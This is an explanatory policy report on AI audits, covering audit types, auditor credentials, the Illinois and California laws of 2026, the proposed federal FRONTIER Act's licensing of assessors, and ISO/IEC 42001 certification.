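# Rules for AI Audits: Who May Conduct Them, How Auditors Are Credentialed and What Follows from the Results

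## What is an AI audit, and what must a policy on audits decide?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. The name and much of the logic come from financial auditing, where an outside accountant checks a company's books so that investors do not have to take the company's word for them. Those who rely on AI audits in a similar way include job applicants, hospitals that buy diagnostic software, insurers and regulators. Few of them could examine a system themselves, and developers keep many of the relevant details confidential.

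### The parts of an audit, and its neighbours

An audit has an auditor, an auditee (the company or body under examination), criteria, and a conclusion for someone else's use. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who do this work, similarly describes an auditor who judges a system by specific criteria and gives findings to the auditee, the public, or another body such as a regulator or a court. An examination with no outside user is internal quality control, and one without criteria can produce impressions but can't establish whether the auditee passed.

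An audit can cover a single piece of software or the whole company that develops it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the most capable ("frontier") models should examine the whole company, because harm can also come from weak information security or from a model the company uses only internally.

People often apply the word "audit" to other activities. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, found that writers use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming and evaluation interchangeably. The differences matter for policy:

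- A model evaluation is a measurement, such as a model's score on a fixed set of questions. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on reporting such results, treats the evaluation as the test that an auditor runs within an audit. The score is evidence. Someone still has to judge whether it is good enough.
- In red-teaming, testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Some red teams hunt for harms nobody foresaw and others probe one particular safeguard. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the system meets a standard.
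- An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's effects on people, normally before launch. An auditor may later check whether the organisation did one properly.
- Product certification is a finding that a product meets a technical standard. In the European Union, organisations known as notified bodies assess some AI systems in this way before sale.

Specialists disagree about terminology. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for tests of the technology and uses "assurance" for those tests combined with a review of the organisation's processes. A reader who sees "audit" in a statute or a press release therefore has to find out what the auditor examined.

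### First, second and third parties

The auditee's own staff conduct first-party audits. They know the system and have full access, but the public rarely learns what they found. One exception came in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The auditee's contractors or business partners conduct second-party audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the firm ORCAA to conduct one. ORCAA reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company.

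A third-party auditor is an outsider with no stake in the result. The news organisation ProPublica acted as one when it analysed a score used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Third-party auditors can publish what they like, but they often have to work without the auditee's internal records.

Second-party and third-party audits can be hard to tell apart. Academic researchers examined the code of pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company paid through a research grant to their university before it had seen any results, and the contract barred it from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. These protections were unusually strong, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that when pymetrics advertised a "third-party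 audit", other researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that its employees were among the authors.

Under their strict definition of a third party, which rules out any contract with the auditee, most of the auditors in recent legislation would be second parties. The Illinois and federal texts of 2026 use "third party" for an auditor whom the developer hires and pays, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the result.

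### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what a law, or its own published framework, required. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough, whatever its framework contains, so a company can pass one and fail the other.

New York City requires an independent measurement of the impact ratio of tools that rank job applicants. This ratio is the selection rate for one demographic group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. Tests for discrimination in US employment commonly flag ratios below 0.80. A compliance auditor only has to confirm that the measurement took place and that the arithmetic is right. An adequacy assessor would also ask whether 0.70 is tolerable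 for this job and whether the people the tool ranks highly do the job better.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models above a legal threshold of computing power. Auditors usually judge it against its frontier AI framework, the protocol it publishes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a framework promises a test before every release for whether the model can help with biological weapons, a compliance auditor looks for the test's date, its result and the manager's sign-off, while an adequacy assessor asks whether the test would detect a dangerous model and whether the company set a sensible threshold for danger.

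The criteria for a compliance audit are written down, so two competent auditors should usually reach the same answer, and a regulator can tell when one of them got it wrong. But a developer who writes the criteria can make them easy to meet. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could verify that and learn almost nothing. Developers also have an incentive to make only a few vague promises, because an auditor can find more fault with many precise ones. Minimum legal requirements for the framework reduce this problem, though they probably do not remove it.

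An adequacy assessment requires somebody to decide what "good enough" means. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require compliance audits of large developers and also adequacy assessments of the very largest. Its test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Honest assessors could disagree widely, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is.

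In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter of such assessments likened them to an "independent crash test" of the product. The comparison seems to overstate the present state of the science, because carmakers know fairly well which crashes to stage and AI assessors are less sure what to test.

Confusing the two kinds of examination is itself dangerous. Auditors speak of an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor undertook to check. Many people who read that a developer "passed its audit" will conclude that its models are safe, even though the auditor may have confirmed only that the developer followed its own plan.

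### What a credential proves about an auditor

Governments and professional bodies can vouch for auditors in several ways, and the words for them sound more alike than they are.

| Credential | What the auditor has to do | What it proves | Can others do the work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Join a public list, usually without a test of skill | The auditor has given its details and the authorities can find it | No |
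| Designation | Show a state that it meets published criteria | It met those criteria when the state decided | Yes |
| Licensing | Obtain government permission for a given kind of audit | It satisfied the conditions of the licence, which may be strict or lax | No |
| Accreditation | Pass an examination by a body that assesses auditing organisations | That body found it competent and impartial | Yes, unless a law or a client insists on it |

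The rigour of a credential depends more on the conditions for getting it than on its name, and no credential proves that a particular audit was done well. The FRONTIER Act would license its adequacy assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but only after the government found that an applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan was adequate. California's SB 813 uses the same name for assessors whom the state designates. Accreditation depends on agreed professional standards, and RTAU (2021), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, named the lack of them as one of the main barriers to this kind of assurance for AI.

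### The chain of decisions

A favourable report reaches its reader only after a series of decisions, and a policy on audits has to settle each of them.

1. Duty. A law has to name the companies or systems that need an audit, and say how often. Where audits stay voluntary, Brundage and colleagues warn, responsible developers carry a cost that their rivals avoid.
2. Choice of auditor. Someone selects the auditor and someone pays. Often the auditee does both, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to soften the findings.
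3. Access. The auditor needs records, staff and systems. In most outside evaluations of AI models, testers can send queries and read the answers but cannot look inside.
4. Testing. The method has to fit the criteria, and the parties may not agree on one. An independent monitor of Upstart, a US lending company, reached an impasse with the company over how to decide whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory lending model existed. The dispute turned on the treatment of statistical uncertainty.
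5. Report. The people who rely on the conclusion need to see it, along with its limits. HireVue released ORCAA's report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results.
6. Response. Somebody must correct what the auditor found, or face a penalty. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own internal evaluations.
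7. Discipline of the auditor. An auditor who signs a careless or dishonest report has to risk something by it, such as a licence.

A hypothetical case shows how one omission from the data can hide a disparity from an otherwise sound audit. A company sells a tool that screens CVs. The law requires a yearly audit, a regulator picks the auditor, the auditor is skilled and honest, and the full report goes online. But before the tool scores anyone, a filter rejects applicants with a career gap of more than a year, and the company gives the auditor records only for applicants who received a score. The filter removes 10 of the 200 men who apply and 100 of the 200 women. The tool then selects 40% of those left in each group, or 76 men and 40 women. The auditor calculates an impact ratio of 1.0 and reports no sign of bias. Across all applicants, the selection rates are 38% for men and 20% for women,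 a ratio of 0.53.

Every figure in that report is correct, but the report is useless to a woman whom the filter rejected. The auditor's honesty and the report's publication did not make up for the gap in access, and if anything they made the report more convincing. A reader could have spotted the problem only if the auditor had been required to state which records the company supplied.

The filter in this example sits outside the scoring model, where AI evaluators seldom look. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They point out that aerospace auditors test for a fault at the level where it arises, so they must test the whole system to find a fault that arises there.

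### Why the question became pressing in 2026

For several years the market for AI audits grew without an established profession of AI auditors. In 2022 Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people in 189 organisations with some connection to the work. Of the 152 who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told them in an interview that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". In 2023 the institute warned that companies were selling audits without agreement on standards, methods or which harms to look for.

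Researchers have not since settled on a common approach. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents from a late 2024 search on audits that examine more than the model itself. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed or sketched an approach instead of applying an existing one, and there were more than 28 distinct approaches among the proposals. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (September 2026) still describes effective assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy challenge.

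On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a broader move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. The FRONTIER Act followed later in July and is pending before a US House committee, according to the *US HB9925* page of the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

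The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require audits starting in January 2028 and would require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but nobody has yet written them for the safety of frontier models.

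## Who is legally allowed to conduct an AI audit?

At the end of 2026, any organisation or individual in the United States can generally examine an AI system and call the result an audit. Two state laws passed in 2026 will restrict who may conduct particular kinds of audit. A third state law creates a voluntary credential for auditors. A bill in Congress would go furthest, by reserving some assessments for federally licensed organisations.

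| Rule | Work it covers | What the auditor needs | Start | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audits of large frontier developers | Demonstrated competence, but no licence or place on a list | 1 January 2028 | Outsiders with no record of employing or contracting with frontier-safety experts |
| California AB 1405 | Audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law | A place on the state registry | 1 January 2029 | Anyone who has not registered |
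| California SB 813 | Assessments of AI risk, where someone chooses to buy one | Nothing, unless the assessor wants the title of IVO | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Yearly compliance audits | Demonstrated competence, as in Illinois | One year after enactment | As in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Continuing adequacy assessments | A federal licence | One year after the first suitable licence | Anyone without a licence, except a licensee's subcontractors |

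### Illinois: a competence rule without a list

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it.

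Few companies will be large enough to need an audit. The law counts a model as "frontier" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The auditor checks whether such a company has met every duty in the law's main section. These duties include following its own framework, publishing the required report with each new model, sending the state its summaries of risk from internal use, and making no misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

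The Illinois statute requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, but it does not define the "third party" who does this work. The wording suits organisations better than individuals. An accounting firm that has contracted with two safety researchers would seem to qualify, while a leading researcher who has never employed or contracted with anyone might not. The statute sets no minimum number of experts or years of experience, so a new firm could presumably qualify soon after its first hires.

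The developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. No state body has to approve the choice, and officials may not learn who did the work until they receive the report. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so members of the public can't sue a developer they think hired an incompetent auditor. To challenge the choice, the attorney general would have to prove that the auditor lacked competence, which the law barely defines.

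### California's registry

The Illinois law closely resembles earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York. The main difference, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), is the audit requirement. California's frontier law imposes duties on developers but does not require them to hire anyone to check their compliance. In September 2026, however, California passed two laws about the people who might do such checks.

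AB 1405 is the stricter of the two. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering, so an unregistered firm would break the law just by advertising the service.

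A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 does not require any company to have one. But if a developer voluntarily paid an outside auditor in 2029 to confirm that the developer follows the framework California law requires it to publish, that would appear to be a covered audit, and the auditor would have to be on the registry.

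The definition changed considerably as the bill moved through the legislature. In 2025 the bill set up what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) calls an enrolment process, and it covered only audits required by state statute, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*. The final version also covers voluntary audits, but it may exclude some technical work. An earlier draft of the companion law, SB 813, defined a covered audit as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced that with language about internal controls, a concept from accounting. Someone who only measures a chatbot's error rate, without examining the company's procedures, may not be conducting a covered audit.

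To register, an auditor submits its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must cite the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable, though the auditor may redact trade secrets. The auditor also pays an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Applicants take no examination, and the statute lists no grounds for the agency to reject an applicant who files everything and pays. Once registered, an auditor must staff each audit with people who collectively have the skills to do it.

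The statute requires auditors to show their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. It also requires the state to declare that registration is not an endorsement, but only on the agency's website. A hospital manager who sees "California registered AI auditor" and a number in a brochure might reasonably but wrongly assume that the state had tested the firm.

The scope of the ban is also unclear. The law defines an "AI auditor" as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, but it forbids any unregistered "person" to conduct a covered audit. Read literally, the ban could cover a company's own compliance staff, or a campaign group that investigates whether a developer is obeying California law. It seems more plausible that the ban covers only outside auditors to whom the auditee has given access, because the law also requires registered auditors to deliver a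 report to the auditee and avoid employment ties with it, and those rules make sense only for such auditors. The agency can issue regulations and should settle this before 2029.

#### The accountants' exemption

Accountants must also register. Once accountants with a California licence or firms with a state permit have registered, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and competence. It also treats their reports as having the required contents, as long as the reports address the same subject matter. Both provisions apply only if the accountant or firm complies with California's accountancy statute, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the AICPA's standards for attestation, the branch of accounting in which a practitioner reports on someone else's claims.

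There is a fair argument for exempting accountants, since they already answer to a licensing board and two overlapping sets of independence rules could conflict. But the paragraph they are deemed to satisfy also requires specialised expertise for the system under audit and lets the agency adopt further professional standards. If the agency decided in 2030 that every audit of a medical AI system needed a clinician on the team, an AI-testing start-up would have to find one. An accounting firm could argue that it had already met the AICPA's general duty of professional competence, and it would probably be right under the text.

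### California's voluntary designation

The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, the same day AB 1405 became law, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework" and gives its effective date as 1 January. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and application requirements for designation as an IVO. There is no deadline for designating the first IVO.

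An applicant will have to submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess the risks of a system in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies that IVOs might assess will therefore help decide who can become an IVO. That may be hard to avoid because those companies employ so many of the experts, and requiring engineers from competing companies offers some protection against any single firm's preferences.

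Nobody has to engage an IVO as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in California, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to do so anyway. In the first, certification by a body that the attorney general had designated would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care until the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A developer's lawyers may still find that useful, but it offers much less protection than immunity.

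The legislature also dropped a more ambitious structure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a version with a new standards commission and two levels of standard, one for compliance with state law and one for safety well beyond the legal minimum. Buyers could have learned something about adequacy from the second level. Only a title remains, and its meaning depends on criteria the agency has not yet written.

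The two California laws overlap, but neither replaces the other. An IVO that wants to conduct covered audits in 2029 will also have to register under AB 1405, because SB 813 does not exempt IVOs from the registry. Registered auditors can continue to work without IVO status.

Designation could still matter outside California. From January 2028, Illinois developers need an auditor with demonstrated competence, and a designation would be convenient evidence of it. But California's criteria may not appear until the day the Illinois duty begins, so many developers will probably have to choose their first auditor before any IVO exists. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step towards future audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Designations and registrations look more likely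 to come in 2028 and 2029.

### The federal bill's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act would divide developers into two tiers by size and apply a different entry rule to each. The lower tier covers developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The upper tier covers "very large" developers, which had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period.

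These thresholds would cover different companies from the Illinois one. A start-up that trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $150 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A retail group with $10 billion in yearly revenue that trained one frontier model for $400 million, and spent nothing else on AI, would need one in Illinois but not under the federal bill. In a statement, the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, defends the emphasis on spending as a way to spare smaller innovators.

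Developers in both tiers would need a yearly compliance audit, for which the bill copies the Illinois approach almost word for word. The very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess continually whether their frameworks are adequate. A well-qualified university group could therefore audit the biggest developer's compliance with its framework without anyone's permission, but would need a licence to assess the framework's adequacy.

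### How an organisation would get a licence

Under the U.S. House bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licence. The bill outlines the process, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the detailed rules.

1. The applicant submits a plan that sets out the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring of risks and response to them.
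2. The plan describes how the applicant would prescribe corrective action after finding a weakness, and how it would check that the developer carried it out.
3. The applicant explains how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change.
4. It names any subcontractors it intends to use and gives their technical qualifications, along with those of its own assessment staff.
5. The Under Secretary decides whether to grant the licence, and may draw on expert panels for particular catastrophic risks. To grant it, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

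That last finding is very demanding if read literally. An assessor can recommend that a company strengthen its security but can't ensure that it does. The bill allows for this elsewhere, since an IVO would not lose its licence because a developer ignored its sound advice. The Under Secretary would probably ask whether a plan would produce acceptable safety if the developer followed it. Even so, the government would have to judge whether a set of tests and procedures can establish that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

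Because applicants propose their own methods, two licensees could measure the same danger in different ways. This variety is useful while the science is young, since a single official test might entrench a mistake, but it could also let a developer choose the IVO whose methods suited it best. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and stricter requirements would leave developers less room to do this.

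Smaller organisations can take part in audits as subcontractors. A laboratory with expertise in biological weapons but none in corporate governance could hardly assess a whole company, but it could run the biological tests for a licensee. The licensee would remain fully responsible for the work. The subcontractor would not need its own licence, but it would have the same obligations as the licensee for its share of the work, including the rules on conflicts of interest. A university laboratory with research grants from AI companies might find those rules difficult to meet.

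Under the bill, very large developers would have to retain an IVO within one year of the day the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules, the duty would begin no earlier than about a year and a half after enactment, and the time taken by the first application would delay it further. The duty would never begin if no applicant passed.

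Licensing just one organisation could cause the opposite problem. Suppose there were five very large developers, and the only licensee had enough staff for two. Under the bill's wording, the one-year period would start for all five. The three without an IVO at the end of it would each face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $90 million for a three-month delay. A sensible attorney general would probably not pursue a developer that had no IVO to hire, but the risk of penalties would still press the Under Secretary to license more organisations quickly, including weaker ones.

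### Status of the bill, and its effect on the states

The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and a second committee on 23 July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and wanted to add language on containing models. OpenAI, which the bill would regulate, endorsed it that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but the bill did not get a quick vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills to clear committee had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so nobody currently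 needs the licence it would require.

If the bill passed, states could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that places new substantive obligations on AI developers in certain areas, including third-party auditing of catastrophic risks. Scott Peters, another sponsor, presents uniform national standards as an alternative to fifty different state regimes. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three state frontier laws are already similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, which weakens the complaint about inconsistency. Illinois's audit duty is the main difference among them, and it is also the state rule discussed here that is most exposed to being overridden.

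Whether the bill would override the Illinois duty depends partly on the word "new". Illinois could argue that an obligation already in law when Congress acted is not new. A developer would answer that the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and that a ban on enforcement would have little effect if it exempted existing laws. The developer's reading seems somewhat stronger, but a court would have to decide.

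California's laws look safer because the federal ban concerns obligations on developers. AB 1405 places its obligations on auditors, and SB 813 does not require developers to do anything. New York City's rule on hiring tools should also survive, because the areas where the bill bans regulation all concern catastrophic risk, and the bill expressly lets states and cities regulate those who use AI systems.

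Two other 2026 initiatives don't change who may conduct an AI audit. The White House accord of 29 September calls for outside assessors but doesn't specify who qualifies. In Virginia, a study examined licensing but did not itself set rules on who may audit.

### How strict should the entry rules be?

No auditor has yet been accepted or rejected under any of these rules, so the debate over how strict they should be is based on reasoning about incentives and very little evidence.

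Those who favour strict entry requirements worry about false assurance. The people who rely on an audit usually can't judge the auditor, and a confident report from an unqualified one may be worse than no report, because it leads regulators and customers to stop looking for problems. Under an open rule such as Illinois's, a developer can pick the least capable firm that could plausibly pass as competent. Licensing lets someone other than the developer examine the firm before it signs any audit, which is important for catastrophic risks. If a bad audit of a hiring tool comes to light, another auditor can repeat the calculation and the employer can compensate the applicants, but if an assessor wrongly approves safeguards against a biological weapon, the harm may be irreversible.

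However, a licence reduces false assurance only if the licensing authority can tell good assessors from bad. Where experts disagree about methods, officials may fall back on things that are easy to check, such as the number of staff with doctorates or the length of the procedures manual. An assessor could score well on these and still miss a dangerous capability, and its report would carry the government's authority. California's registry carries a milder form of this risk because it gives assessors official numbers without testing them.

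The practical objection to strict entry requirements is that there are too few auditors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found few people who had ever taken part in an AI audit, and most of those had presumably never examined a frontier developer. MultiState estimates that the field has about a year and a half from the passage of the Illinois law to build the expertise the law will require. A demanding licence would shrink the pool further just as demand was growing fastest. The proposed FRONTIER Act, apparently drafted with this problem in mind, would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entry. Congress would still have to act on any shortage the reports revealed.

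Strict entry requirements can also protect incumbents. A large firm can assign a team to a licence application and spread the cost over many clients, while a group of five specialists may have to stop work for months to prepare one. Established firms can also press for rules that match what they already do, and California's treatment of accountants shows what such a rule might look like. But the federal requirement of independence from the AI industry could disadvantage some of the biggest firms. A consultancy that earns large sums by installing AI systems for clients might struggle to show that it is independent, as might a small evaluator that gets most of its income from AI developers. If the Under Secretary interpreted independence very strictly, hardly anyone with relevant experience would qualify for a licence.

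These rules restrict who may perform particular audits, but they mostly leave academics and civil society groups free to publish independent criticism. ProPublica would not have needed a credential under any of them to publish its analysis of the score used on criminal defendants. SB 813 lists academic institutions and nonprofits among those that can become IVOs. AB 1405's definition of an auditor omits them, but many are legally corporations and could presumably register that way. Outsiders without a credential would lose the chance to perform official audits, and with it the right to see a developer's internal records. Researchers who are good at finding problems that companies have overlooked would then have only what they could learn from the public product.

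These considerations favour different rules for different audits. An impact ratio is easy to recalculate, so a registry and the threat of exposure may be enough for auditors of hiring tools. Whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgement that few readers could check, and there would be few enough assessments for a regulator to examine each assessor closely. A licence is easier to defend for that work, and the FRONTIER Act is right to require one only there. But its starting rule should change. Congress could start each developer's one-year period only when a licensee has offered to take that developer on, or it could grant provisional licences for narrower assessments while the field grows. The first change would let a developer delay by rejecting every offer on some pretext, so the bill would also have to define which refusals are reasonable.

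## How is an auditor's competence tested?

Illinois will require auditors with "demonstrated competence", and the FRONTIER Act would license only assessors whose plans the government found adequate. Both depend on someone being able to tell a good AI auditor from a bad one. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

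Several institutions vouch for AI auditors or are preparing to. Accreditation bodies examine the firms that certify companies, EU governments designate notified bodies, and professional associations set exams for individuals. Nearly all of them check an auditor's qualifications, staffing and procedures, but hardly anyone tests auditors by giving them an AI system with a known fault to find.

### What AI auditors said in 2022

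*Who Audits the Auditors?* reports the first broad attempt to find out how AI auditors work. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini interviewed ten leading figures and used the interviews to write a survey. Ninety of the 152 respondents were in the United States, and there was one auditor each in Africa, Asia and South America, so the results mostly describe American and European practice.

In 2022 there was no agreed syllabus on which to test AI auditors. Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% used none of the ready-made audit software that the survey listed. "There are literally no standards", said the head of internal audit at a social media company. Most auditors favoured things they could measure. About three-quarters checked a system's accuracy or fairness on sample data, but only about half looked at how the company had built it or whether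 people could report harm and appeal.

Clients could not easily judge auditors by their past work either. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results, and several of the others cited confidentiality agreements. Yet when respondents named the best auditors in the field, everyone named by more than one of them had published at least one audit. Peers were judging competence by work they could read. That is probably better evidence than an exam result, but an auditor whose clients all insist on secrecy can't supply it.

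The researchers recommended a formal system for evaluating auditors and, potentially, accreditation by a professional association, a public agency or an international standards body. But 75 of their respondents ranked accreditation last among 13 regulatory priorities. The low ranking doesn't mean they opposed it. The top priority was a law requiring audits, and accreditation may have seemed pointless while few companies had to hire an auditor.

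Costanza-Chock and colleagues also worried that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, or could exclude journalists and community groups who are good at exposing harm. But they heard auditors doubt their peers' rigour. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, feared that some technically competent people were naive enough to be "taken in" by a narrow audit. That weakness would be hard to detect with a written exam.

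### The accreditation chain

In older fields, such as food safety and information security, clients seldom examine an auditor themselves. They rely on a chain of organisations, each checking the next. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) describe the European version in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system well but have some stake in it.

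1. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit organisation with public authority. Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate it periodically.
2. A certification firm applies to that body for accreditation. Assessors read the firm's procedures, check how it selects and trains its auditors, and watch some of them at work with a real client.
3. The accredited firm sends a team to the auditee. The team reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, and compares what it finds with a published standard.
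4. If the team finds no serious gap, the firm issues a certificate to the auditee. For management systems, the firm normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment every three years.

The United States has no single public accreditor, so private organisations accredit the firms that assess AI companies. In January 2025, for example, Schellman, an assessment firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, certified Anthropic's management of AI.

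One advantage of the chain is that a hospital in Spain can rely on a certificate from a German firm it has never heard of, because the accreditation body has examined that firm and can withdraw its accreditation. Another is that the firm has to keep its procedures in order between visits.

Its weakness is that most of the checks are indirect. The accreditor asks whether the firm has a sound way to choose competent auditors, and the auditors ask whether the company has a sound way to test its models. Every step can be completed without anyone outside the company running the model. The second step comes closest to a direct test, because assessors watch an audit. They can see whether the auditor samples records sensibly and follows up evasive answers. But they can't tell whether the auditor missed a fault in the client's system unless they already know about it.

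### Certifying how a company manages AI

The main standard that certification firms apply to AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers a company's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI work. The company must decide which activities the management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It then chooses controls, and must justify leaving out any of the 38 listed in an annex, which cover matters such as the quality of training data and records of a system's design. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what went wrong.

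ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the certification firm. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems of any kind (ISO, 2025). The general standard already covers impartiality and the conduct of audits, but a firm could satisfy it with staff who had only examined factories. The new standard includes specific competence criteria for certification staff because the market is new, according to *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a page from BSI, the British standards and certification organisation. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the AI issues the standard addresses.

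Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for auditors, as criteria for assessing certification firms, according to its scope statement (ISO, 2025). This fills a gap, because companies were already buying ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025.

Even a competent certification firm can't tell a customer much about how a model behaves, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limits on behaviour. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that answer questions about medicines. One decides to tolerate wrong dosages in 5% of answers and the other in 0.1%. Both test their chatbots, record the results, get a manager's approval and investigate any breach of their limit. An auditor might question the 5% limit if it conflicted with the company's own policy or the law, but otherwise both companies could be certified. A pharmacist couldn't learn from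 the certificates that one company tolerates fifty times the error rate of the other.

A further problem is that the certificate lasts three years, and the company may replace the model behind its product several times in that period. The certificate stays valid as long as the company follows its procedures with each new model.

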